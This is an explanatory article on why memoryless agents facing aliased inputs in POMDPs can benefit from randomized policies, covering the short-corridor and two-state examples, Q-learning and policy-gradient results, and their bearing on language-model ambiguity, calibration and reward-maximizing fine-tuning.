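# Optimal stochastic behaviour under aliased inputs, and what reward maximization does to it

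## Policies, aliased inputs and calibration

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Some policies always choose the same action in the same circumstances, and others choose at random, with a set probability for each action. An agent that sees everything relevant never needs to randomize, but one that cannot tell two situations apart sometimes does. Language models are often in that position, because two people can type the same words and need different answers. Yet the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant usually leaves it with one confident reply. Whether anything is lost depends on whether the ambiguous input comes back before the outcome is final, what the training objective rewards, and whether the model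 can put its uncertainty into words.

### States, observations and policies

The state is the agent's full situation, including whatever the agent cannot see. In each state the agent takes an action, collects some reward and moves to a next state. Its return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Both the agent's actions and the environment's responses can be random, so the goal is to maximize the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. If the agent sees the whole state, and the state contains everything that affects what comes next, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

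Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of selecting each possible action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability in a given state on one action, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over several.

Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and the reason is short. Let $q_*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that randomizes in $s$ gets the weighted average

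$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q_*(s,a),$$

and a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. Moving all the probability onto a best action therefore costs nothing. The agent can do this state by state, because its choice in one state places no restriction on its choice in another. Ties leave room for randomness but create no need for it. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, reach the same result by geometry: long-run reward is a linear function on a convex polytope, such a function has a maximum at a corner, and deterministic policies realize the corners.

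In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. An aliased input is an observation that is identical in two or more states calling for different actions (roboticists call this "perceptual aliasing"). A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so it must assign the same action probabilities in every state that produces that observation. Montúfar and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent senses only the walls immediately around it. Two cells look the same, and an agent that always makes the same move in both gets stuck in a loop and never reaches the reward, while an agent that chooses randomly between east and west eventually does. The usual citation for the general point, that a stochastic memoryless policy can outperform every deterministic one, is an earlier two-state counterexample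 published by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan in 1994.

The other way to handle aliased inputs is memory, since past observations may show which cell the agent is in. An agent with full memory can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it after every step. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe how this turns a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. A policy can then once more map each belief to a single action. However, no algorithm can compute optimal POMDP policies in general. Limiting the memory makes the problem decidable but may reduce reward, and randomizing can make up for some of the missing memory.

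### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model is a policy with the prompt as input and the reply as action. In the usual training set-up, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, the score applies to the reply as a whole, and the reply does not determine the next prompt. Problems with this one-step structure are called bandits.

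Sampling temperature sets how random the policy is. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it computed. A lower temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. For a choice between two one-token answers at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0 gives 100% and 0%.

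Suppose that people ask a model "How many fluid ounces are in a pint?" Americans send 60% of these queries, and the right answer for them is 16. Britons send the other 40%, and the right answer for them is 20. The prompt does not show which country the user is from. The percentages are invented, but this kind of ambiguity is common. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) gives a similar example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which most likely refers to the US bill but could refer to the Canadian or Australian one.

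There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Writers on language-model training, Lambert among them, treat the prompt as the state. For most purposes this is harmless, but for the pint question it is wrong: the state includes the asker's country, and the prompt is only an observation, identical in two states that call for different replies. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, set things up the other way, with the user's intended task hidden and the conversation as all that the assistant observes. They gave 14 models deliberately vague requests and let them ask questions before committing. The models picked out the intended task from 15 candidates 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the domain, against 48% for people. (The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the numbers may understate what they can do.)

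### Base models, RLHF, RLVR and the KL penalty

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues documents and answers questions only as a by-product. In Lambert's example, a large base model asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia.

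Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. People compare pairs of its replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The first model is then trained further to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the reply with a known answer or running software tests. This method suits mathematics and code. If the answer key for the pint question listed only 16, the check would mark every correct reply to a Briton wrong.

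Both are forms of reward-maximizing fine-tuning, and both can include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trainer multiplies it by a coefficient beta and subtracts the result from the reward, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a saved copy from before this stage. In RLHF the penalty is mainly a safeguard, because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone "may exploit reward-model errors" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the reference model answers the pint question with 16 on 60% of samples and 20 on the rest, a model that always answers 16 receives a penalty of beta times ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 beta. The smaller beta is, the further the best available policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

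### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and many good answers

A model's answers can vary from sample to sample for reasons other than ambiguity. The model may not know the one right answer, as with "How many fluid ounces did the old Scottish pint hold?", or the question may have many right answers, as with "Name a drink that people buy by the pint", where beer and milk are both correct. A model should look up a fact it lacks and ask about or spell out an ambiguity, but it can pick any answer when several are equally good.

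Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, and write the probability of an answer as a sum over meanings:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\, P(d \mid q).$$

A model that has learned both pint sizes and weighs the two readings correctly answers 16 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. Another model has learned the American pint but answers 16 half the time on the British reading, so it gives 16 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its answers look more certain even though it has learned less. Nahum and colleagues call this kind of contamination epistemic leakage, and they argue for measuring ambiguity without using the answers. Their method has a model list possible clarifications of the question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy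 of the groups, which for a 60/40 split is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1.

Uncertainty is usually labelled "epistemic" if more knowledge would reduce it and "aleatoric" if not, but these labels don't help much with ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues classify ambiguity as aleatoric, yet Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a single question to the user can remove it. They prefer to treat ambiguity, missing knowledge and multiple valid answers as separate sources of uncertainty.

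Their experiment shows why the separation matters. They built 539 triplets of questions on matching subjects: one version with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one with a crucial detail removed. They then ran 16 methods of scoring uncertainty on five models, none of them a reasoning model. Multiple valid answers raised the uncertainty scores, as expected, since ten equally good answers each get a probability of only 10%. Ambiguity lowered the scores. The models almost never asked for clarification, but settled on one reading and answered it consistently. Uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models had simply got wrong, so consistent answers are poor evidence that a prompt was clear.

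Ambiguity is common. Cole and colleagues report that annotators had judged more than half the questions in a widely used set of search queries to be underspecified. Detecting ambiguity is still hard. Their best method classified questions as ambiguous or not with 58% accuracy, compared with 53% for always answering "ambiguous". Three years later, Nahum and colleagues' clarification method scored 63 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

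### Where uncertainty can show

A model's uncertainty about the pint can show in its answer probability, the chance that it produces a given answer when sampled. One can estimate this by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often that answer appears. Cole and colleagues drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and took the share that matched the temperature-0 answer. Counting has an advantage over using the model's probability for a single reply, because it can group "16", "sixteen" and "16 fluid ounces", which are different strings with separate probabilities.

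It can also show in stated confidence, a probability or verbal hedge that the model writes in its reply. Nothing in the way a model generates replies forces "I'm 60% sure" to match how often it gives that answer. A model can write those words even when it answers 16 in all of a hundred samples.

Alternatively, the model can put the uncertainty into the content of its reply, as in "16 in the US, 20 in the UK". A model that writes this every time follows a deterministic policy and expresses no doubt, but it misleads nobody. Low randomness in the replies is therefore not the same as overconfidence.

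### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when the probability it gives its answers matches how often they are right. Of all the answers given 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Cole and colleagues use a version of ECE that sorts predictions by confidence into ten bins of equal size, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. On unambiguous search questions, they found an ECE of 0.103 when confidence came from repeated samples and 0.141 when it came from the probability the model assigned to its reply.

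The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Suppose 100 people ask the pint question, 60 of them American, and the model answers 16 to everyone unless it learns the asker's country:

| Model | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
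|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 16, states 60% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Answers 16, states 90% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Answers 16, states 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learns the country, states 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Calibration error cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. Both models are honest about their accuracy, and only one of them is useful to a Briton. The Brier score does distinguish them, because it also charges for uncertainty that remains. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

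$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is 0.24 for the pint question, and no choice of $p$ can reduce it. The squared term is zero only at $p = q$, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

A model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities can differ in calibration. The model in the top row has perfectly calibrated stated confidence, but it gives probability 1 to an answer that is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.4. A model that samples 16 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4 has calibrated answer probabilities without stating any confidence.

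## Two states that look identical, and a short corridor

The 60/40 odds on the pint question match a belief about who is asking. An agent can also have a reason to randomize that has little to do with belief. Like the agent in the maze, it may get stuck if it doesn't. The usual example, from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), has only two states.

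### Two states, one observation

The agent has two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, B gives R and moves the agent back to the first, while A gives −R and leaves it where it is. The correct action therefore alternates as long as the agent keeps choosing it. Both states produce the same observation.

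With R = 1 and a discount of 0.9, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is what an agent that sees the state earns. Suppose an agent sees only the observation and always plays A. If it starts in the first state, it earns 1, moves to the second state, and loses 1 on every step after that, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in the second state, its return is −10. An agent that tosses a fair coin is as likely to gain 1 as to lose 1 on every step, whichever state it is in, so its expected return is 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B. At worst, its first action is wrong, so it loses 1 and stays in the same state, but every later action is right, for a return of −1 + 9 = 8.

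Singh and colleagues use this problem to prove four results, which they number as facts.

- **Fact 1:** making just two states of an MDP indistinguishable can cost an arbitrarily large amount of return. Here the best deterministic memoryless policy gets −8 where full sight gets 10. Some researchers had hoped that methods built for MDPs would get only slightly worse when observations were slightly incomplete, and this shows that they need not.
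- **Fact 2:** the best stationary stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than the best stationary deterministic one (0 against −8). "Stationary" means that the policy uses the same probabilities at every step. The guarantee of an optimal deterministic policy therefore fails for memoryless policies once states look alike.
- **Fact 3:** the best stationary stochastic policy can still be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with full sight (0 against 10). Randomizing limits the damage from hidden state without undoing it.
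- **Fact 4:** the best policy can be non-stationary. Alternating gets at least 8, and it involves no randomness at all.

The proofs make the gaps arbitrarily large by increasing R, which only changes the units of reward. The per-step figures are more informative. In the long run, the agent earns +1 a step if it can tell the states apart or has one bit of memory, 0 if it chooses by coin flip, and −1 if it always takes the same action.

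Fact 2 also depends on how much the future counts. For an agent that starts in the lucky state, always playing A does better than the coin when the discount is below 0.5, because the early gain outweighs the later losses. If both starting states are equally likely, the fixed action does worse than the coin at any discount above zero. At a discount of zero, where only the first decision counts, the two policies tie at 0.

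Why should the coin be fair? Suppose that the agent plays A with probability $p$. The more often it plays A, the faster it leaves the state where A is right and the longer it sits in the state where A is wrong. In the long run it spends a share $1-p$ of its time in the first state and $p$ in the second, so its average reward per step is

$$(1-p)(2p-1) + p(1-2p) = -(1-2p)^2.$$

This is −1 at either extreme and 0 at $p = 0.5$. The agent's own choices determine how often each choice is right, and the more consistently it favours one, the less often that one is right.

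Aliasing also makes it harder to say what "best" means. In an MDP, one policy gives the highest return from every state. Singh and colleagues construct problems with hidden state where no policy does this, because making an action more likely on the aliased input raises the return from one starting state and lowers it from another. They recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting state as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

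### The short corridor

The answer to the two-state problem is even odds, which are easy to mistake for total ignorance. The odds in the short corridor, an example from the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, are harder to misread. Three cells that look the same to the agent lie in a row, with the goal beyond the third. The agent starts in the first cell, loses 1 for every step, and can choose left or right. In the first and third cells, it moves in the direction it chooses, except that choosing left in the first cell leaves it where it is. In the middle cell the actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right.

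An agent that could tell the cells apart would choose right, left, right and reach the goal in three steps. A memoryless agent that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two cells forever, and one that always chooses left never leaves the first cell.

Let $p$ be the probability of choosing right, and let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the expected returns from the three cells, with no discounting. Each return is the cost of one step plus the return from wherever that step leads:

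$$v_1 = -1 + p\,v_2 + (1-p)\,v_1$$

$$v_2 = -1 + p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_3$$

$$v_3 = -1 + (1-p)\,v_2$$

The first equation simplifies to $v_1 = v_2 - 1/p$. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives $v_2 = -(3-p)/(p(1-p))$, and therefore

$$v_1 = -\frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator goes to zero at both ends, so the return falls without limit as the policy becomes deterministic in either direction. The derivative is zero where $p^2 - 4p + 2 = 0$, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is $p = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$. The return there is $-(6 + 4\sqrt{2})$, or about −11.7.

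| Policy | Expected steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | never arrives |
| Right with probability 0.05 | 82.1 |
| Right with probability 0.95 | 44.2 |
| Right with probability 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Right with probability 0.586 | 11.7 |
| Right, left, right, by counting steps | 3 |

The 0.05 and 0.95 rows correspond to epsilon-greedy, a common way of choosing actions. An epsilon-greedy agent estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability epsilon it picks at random so that it keeps exploring. With two actions and epsilon at 0.1, it takes the favoured action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The agent can change which action it favours, but it can't use probabilities between these two, so its return is about −44 or −82.

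Finding the exact best probability matters much less than staying away from 0 and 1. A fair coin toss takes only a third of a step longer on average than the best probability. If speed did not matter, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would do, because the agent would eventually reach the goal with probability 1. Badings and colleagues give a small POMDP of this kind, in which the agent only has to reach a target state and can do so with certainty by using either memory or a uniform random choice.

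### Why 0.586 is not a belief

Under the best policy, the agent moves right with probability 0.586, but right is the correct move on about 65% of its steps. The agent spends on average 5.83 steps in the first cell, 4.12 in the middle one and 1.71 in the third, so at a random step its probabilities of being in those cells are 50%, 35% and 15%. Right is correct in the first and third cells, whose probabilities add up to 65%.

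An agent that matched its probability of going right to this 65% would need 11.8 steps, slightly more than the optimum. An agent that always acted on the more likely possibility would go right every time and never reach the goal. The best probability balances two ways of getting stuck, since going right too often keeps the agent in the first two cells and going left too often keeps it against the wall.

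The 65% also depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent goes right 95% of the time, it spends 48% of its steps in the middle cell, so right is correct on only the other 52%. In the pint question, by contrast, 60% of the people asking are American whatever the model replies, so there is a fixed proportion for a probability to match.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) describes a set of problems in which the odds of the agent's actions differ even more clearly from its beliefs about which state it is in. The agent starts in one of several equally likely states and receives no observations. It incurs a penalty at each step, which depends on the state, until it plays the one action that ends the episode from there. With two states and penalties of 1 and 9 per step, a very patient agent should play the two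 escape actions about 25% and 75% of the time. These odds follow the square roots of the penalties (1 to 3), even though the agent initially believes the two states are equally likely.

### Learning the odds

Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, estimates the return from taking each action on each input and then choosing the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate on the next input. The final policy is deterministic because it takes the action with the highest estimate on each input.

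On aliased inputs, the value estimates can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues worked out what Q-learning converges to if the agent explores with fixed probabilities throughout. The result depends on those probabilities, because they determine which hidden state the agent is usually in. If the agent in the two-state problem explores by playing A 90% of the time, it spends 90% of its time in the state where B is right, so the average reward per step is 0.8 for B and −0.8 for A. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning converges to an estimate of 8 for B and 6.4 for A, which implies that the agent should always play B. But always playing B returns −8 at best. If the agent starts playing mostly B, the estimate for A becomes the higher of the two.

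In an MDP, how often the agent tries each action doesn't affect what Q-learning eventually learns, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. This independence is a large part of the method's appeal. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling point out that the same independence becomes a liability when state is hidden, and that Q-learning can then fail to converge even on very simple problems. They favour a related algorithm, Sarsa(λ), which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next and, when λ is large, gives weight to rewards that arrive many steps later.

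Looking further ahead helps because one-step updates pass all information about later payoffs through the aliased input. Singh and colleagues show this with two observations that both lead to a third with no immediate payoff. A payoff of 2 reliably follows a step later if the run began at one of them, but not if it began at the other. A one-step method gives both the same value because it uses only the immediate payoff and the value of the third observation, which are the same in both cases. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages complete returns from many runs, avoids this mistake in tasks that end.

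Monte Carlo estimates are also the basis of the algorithm that the same three researchers published the following year. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, estimate two quantities for each observation $m$. $Q(m,a)$ is how much more than its long-run average the agent collects after taking action $a$ there, and $V(m)$ is the same quantity averaged over the actions it currently takes. The algorithm then shifts a little probability toward actions with $Q(m,a)$ above $V(m)$. If the agent moves a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from its current policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$, the average reward changes by

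$$\epsilon \sum_m P(m) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid m)\,[\,Q(m,a) - V(m)\,] + O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $P(m)$ is how often the agent sees $m$ under its current policy.

Whether an update improves the policy depends on its size. At 90% A in the two-state problem, the average reward is −0.64 a step, and the estimates correctly favour B. Moving to 80% A improves the average to −0.36, but jumping all the way to B, as a standard method for MDPs would, lowers it to −1. By moving gradually, the algorithm can stop where neither action looks better than the other, which in this problem is at 50% A. In general, it is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves.

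The 1995 paper contained no experiments. Three years later Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tried a modified version on four problems:

| Problem | Learned stochastic policy | Best deterministic memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | close to the optimal 0 per step | −1 per step |
| Five-way scissors-paper-stone | close to the optimal 0 per step | −1 per step |
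| Grid world with 11 cells | 0.047 per step | 0.024 per step |
| Job queue | 95% of jobs placed | 87% of jobs placed |

The figures come from single runs, though Williams and Singh say that repeated runs looked similar. In the first problem, the agent started with a 10% chance of choosing A and a 90% chance of choosing B, and moved to roughly even odds. The second problem adds glass and water to stone-paper-scissors. The opponent exploits a record of how often the agent has made each choice, and this record is the hidden state. The best strategy plays stone and water a third of the time each and the other three a ninth each. After 50,000 steps, the agent's probabilities were all within about a percentage point of these values.

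The job queue is the most practical of the four. Jobs of three types arrive, and each of three servers is fastest with one type. The agent sees the type of the next job but not how busy the servers are. The best deterministic policy sends every job to its matching server, but half of all jobs are of the first type, so that server fills up and drops jobs. The learned policy sent about a quarter of the first-type jobs to other servers, even though there was no uncertainty about which server suited them. This cut the share of dropped jobs from 13% to 5%.

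A simpler method also solves the corridor. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 (a different Williams), belongs to the policy-gradient family. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly and do not need to rank the actions by value first. The agent holds a numerical preference for each action, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. After each complete episode, the method changes the parameters $\theta$ for every action it took:

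$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, $G$ is the return from that point to the end of the episode, and $s$ is whatever input the policy receives. Every return in the corridor is negative, so each update makes the actions just taken less likely, and the reduction is much larger after a long episode than after a short one. On average, the updates point in the direction that raises the expected return from the start. This is true whether or not the agent can tell the cells apart.

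REINFORCE approaches the probability of 0.586 because softmax can represent any odds and the corridor's return has a single peak between 0 and 1, so gradient ascent leads to the same maximum from any starting point. In the textbook's experiment, with a well-chosen step size, the average reward per episode approached the optimum within 1,000 episodes. Developers also use policy-gradient methods to fine-tune language models. Those models can represent odds too, so something else must drive them toward a single answer.

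Other problems have several local maxima. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) ran a policy-gradient method from 15 random starting points on a problem with two states, two actions and two observations. Five runs ended at a policy with a value of 0.747, below the optimum of 0.833. The best policy is deterministic, so these runs missed the optimum even though reaching it required no randomness in the final policy.

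### How much randomness a problem needs

An aliased input doesn't have to make the whole policy random. Montúfar and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every finite POMDP, whatever its rewards. Let $|U|$ be the number of observations that can come from more than one state, and $|A|$ the number of actions. Some optimal stationary policy then lies on a face of the set of policies with dimension at most

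$$|U|\,(|A|-1).$$

That is, every observation needs at least one action with nonzero probability, and such a policy never needs more than this many extra actions with nonzero probability in total. In an MDP no observation is ambiguous, so the limit is zero and a deterministic policy is enough, which is the familiar result. In the corridor the limit is 1, which corresponds to the single number $p$. The limit is tight in the worst case: for any numbers of states, observations and actions, some problem needs all the randomness the limit allows.

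Montúfar and colleagues describe a guessing game that requires a lot of randomness. It has $n$ states that look the same and $n$ actions. Only one action is right in each state, and the agent stays in the same state until it takes that action. The best memoryless policy gives every action the same probability.

The limit also lets a learner leave out policies that are more random than necessary. For the maze in which two cells look the same, a general stochastic policy has 30 free parameters and the limit is 6. Montúfar and colleagues compared five families of policies using policy gradient. A family with 23 parameters learned better than the full set of 30, but two much smaller families did poorly.

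Most problems need less randomness than the limit allows. Müller and Montúfar calculated the best memoryless policy for a maze of 13 cells where the agent senses only which directions are open. When it reaches the goal, it starts again from one of two other cells. The 13 cells produce seven observations, four of which fit more than one cell, so with four actions the limit is 12. The best policy randomizes on just two observations. On one, which fits four cells, it goes right 53% of the time and left 47%. On the other, which fits two cells, the split is 48% to 52%. If it always went one way there, the agent could not reach the goal from one of its starting cells. For each of the other two ambiguous observations, the same move is best in every cell that fits, so the policy always makes that move.

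Randomizing may be the wrong response even to a truly aliased input. Montúfar and colleagues describe two identical-looking states in which the right action earns a high reward, the wrong one is disastrous, and a third brings a moderate penalty but leads somewhere safe. An agent that can't tell the states apart may do best to take the third action, because any randomization between the other two risks disaster. It would never take that action if it could distinguish the states.

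Finding the best action probabilities can be very hard. Vlassis and colleagues studied the extreme case of an agent that sees nothing and chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. If its policy must be deterministic, the problem is trivial, because one can try each action and keep the best. If the policy can be stochastic, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems believed to have none. Their proof shows that finding a large set of unconnected points in a network can be recast as choosing these probabilities. The agent that sees nothing is a special case of a memoryless policy in a POMDP, so finding the best memoryless policy is at least as hard in general. These are worst-case results, though, and Müller and Montúfar solved their 13-cell maze in about 0.03 seconds.

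Part of the difficulty is that improvements interfere with one another. In an MDP, a planner can improve its choice in every state at once. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) explains that this fails under aliasing because a change at one step alters both which states the agent is likely to be in later and how much the earlier steps are worth. The paper's algorithm therefore revises one time step at a time, sweeping forward and then backward through the task and recalculating after each change. The return never falls, but the final policy may be only a local optimum.

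### Memory in place of randomness

In the last row of the corridor table, the agent still can't see which cell it is in, but it counts its steps, chooses right, left, right, and reaches the goal in three. Counting removes the need for randomness because it lets the agent choose differently at each step. A memoryless agent must choose right with the same probability $p$ at all three steps, so its chance of walking straight to the goal is $p(1-p)p$. Since $p$ can't be high at the first step and low at the second, the agent has to use an intermediate value.

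An agent with a clock can use a separate probability for each step, and its chance of success becomes $p_1(1-p_2)p_3$. Each probability appears only once, so the chance is linear in any one of them when the others are held fixed, and a linear function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint. The agent can therefore move each probability to 0 or 1 without lowering its chance of success, which here means going right, left, then right. The same reasoning applies when a model answers an ambiguous prompt only once, because some fixed reply earns at least as much reward on average as any random choice among replies.

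Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, prove more generally that if a policy may change from step to step, the best deterministic policy is as good as the best stochastic one, even when the agent keeps track of little besides the step number. In one of their examples, an agent gets no useful observations and must use the same action probabilities at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does best by choosing one of its two actions about 39% of the time. If it can also track the time step, some fixed schedule of actions does at least as well.

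The conclusion also holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. Such an agent could make all its random choices in advance by picking one plan at random, where a plan specifies an action for every possible history. Its expected return is the average of the plans' expected returns, weighted by their probabilities, and the best plan is at least as good as that average.

A single bit of memory is sometimes enough to tell aliased states apart. Peshkin and colleagues use the example of a cart that must drive to a loading point and back again to unload, but cannot sense whether it is loaded. In the middle of the track, it should drive one way with a load and the other way without, but it observes the same thing in both cases. Their solution adds an external bit that the agent can observe and switch on or off. The agent sets the bit one way when it loads and the other way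 when it unloads, so its observations now differ depending on whether it is loaded. Its policy is still memoryless in form, because the memory is part of the input. The text of a conversation is a similar external memory for a language model, and a clarifying question can add to it.

Memory can raise reward much more than randomizing does. In the grid world that Williams and Singh tested, randomizing roughly doubled the average reward, from 0.024 to 0.047, but an earlier method that used memory had reached 0.12. That method had trained for 400,000 steps, though, and Williams and Singh stress that policies without memory are much simpler to carry out.

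Randomizing barely helps in some other aliased problems. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells in which the right action changes on an irregular schedule and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. At a discount of 0.9, the best fixed rule earns about 4.0, and randomizing brought almost no improvement in their simulations. An agent with a clock can follow the schedule and earn the full 10. In the two-state problem, the agent can try again from the same place after a wrong guess, but here it loses all its progress.

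Van Zuijlen and Antunes doubt that the famous examples where randomizing helps are typical. They cite a 2023 method for computing memoryless policies that came within 20% of the full-memory optimum on 60% of a large set of test problems, and earlier work showing that deterministic policies with a long enough window of past observations can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. They restrict their own algorithm to deterministic policies, partly because engineers want predictable behaviour where safety matters. Their policies may change from one time step to the next, so, by Sinha and Mahajan's result, excluding random policies does not lower the best return they can reach.

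## Tasks that allow more than one try

A user who gets the wrong answer to the pint question can press a "regenerate" button. The model then receives the same prompt and none of its earlier replies, so each reply is an independent draw from the same probabilities. A model that always answers 16 will fail a British user no matter how often they press the button. Unlike in the short corridor, the 60/40 odds don't depend on what the model does, so one can ask whether the best policy matches them.

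### Guessing until right

Suppose that answer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and that the model gives it with probability $\pi_i$ on every try. When $i$ is the right answer, the model needs $1/\pi_i$ tries on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Averaging over the possible right answers gives

$$E[\text{tries}] = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Increasing $\pi_i$ slightly lowers this sum at the rate $p_i/\pi_i^2$. If that rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability toward it would help, so at the best policy the rates are all equal. This makes each $\pi_i$ proportional to the square root of $p_i$:

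$$\pi_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}, \qquad E[\text{tries}] = \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}\Big)^2.$$

For the pint question, the best policy answers 16 on 55% of tries and 20 on 45%.

| Policy | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Always 16 | no limit |
| 16 and 20 at 60/40 | 2.00 |
| 16 and 20 at 50/50 | 2.00 |
| 16 and 20 at 55/45 | 1.98 |
| 16 first, then 20 if that was wrong | 1.40 |

Matching the true odds takes as many tries on average as tossing a fair coin. Under matching, every term of the sum is 1, so the expected number of tries equals the number of possible answers, whatever the odds. The square-root policy is only slightly better here, but its advantage grows as the odds become more uneven. If 99% of the people asking were American, matching would still take 2 tries on average, while the square-root policy would answer 16 on 91% of tries and take 1.2 on average.

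Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derive this rule for an agent that does not know which task it has to complete and keeps trying until it succeeds. One of their examples is a physician who does not know a patient's illness and prescribes something at each visit until the patient is cured. A real physician would also remember which treatments had failed, and the last row of the table shows how much remembering helps. Sundaresan found the same rule in information theory for a guesser whose guesses are independent, according to *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020). The rule also accounts for the odds in the escape problem of Vlassis and colleagues, with the penalties in place of the probabilities.

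### When limited training hides the state

This can matter even when the input is unambiguous. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent may observe everything relevant without having learned what it means. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are, but a robot trained in only a few zoos may misread a new map. Looking through the windows of the enclosures works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works more often in the training zoos, so ordinary training teaches the robot to rely on maps, even if it will misread more than 5% of new ones.

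Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an "epistemic POMDP". The hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in, among those consistent with its training data. Each episode starts with a random draw from these environments, weighted by how likely each is given the data, and the agent does not see which one was drawn. If the agent's initial beliefs about the environments were accurate, its expected return in this imagined problem equals its expected return in the real one. The uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data would remove it, but it changes the best policy the same way an aliased input does.

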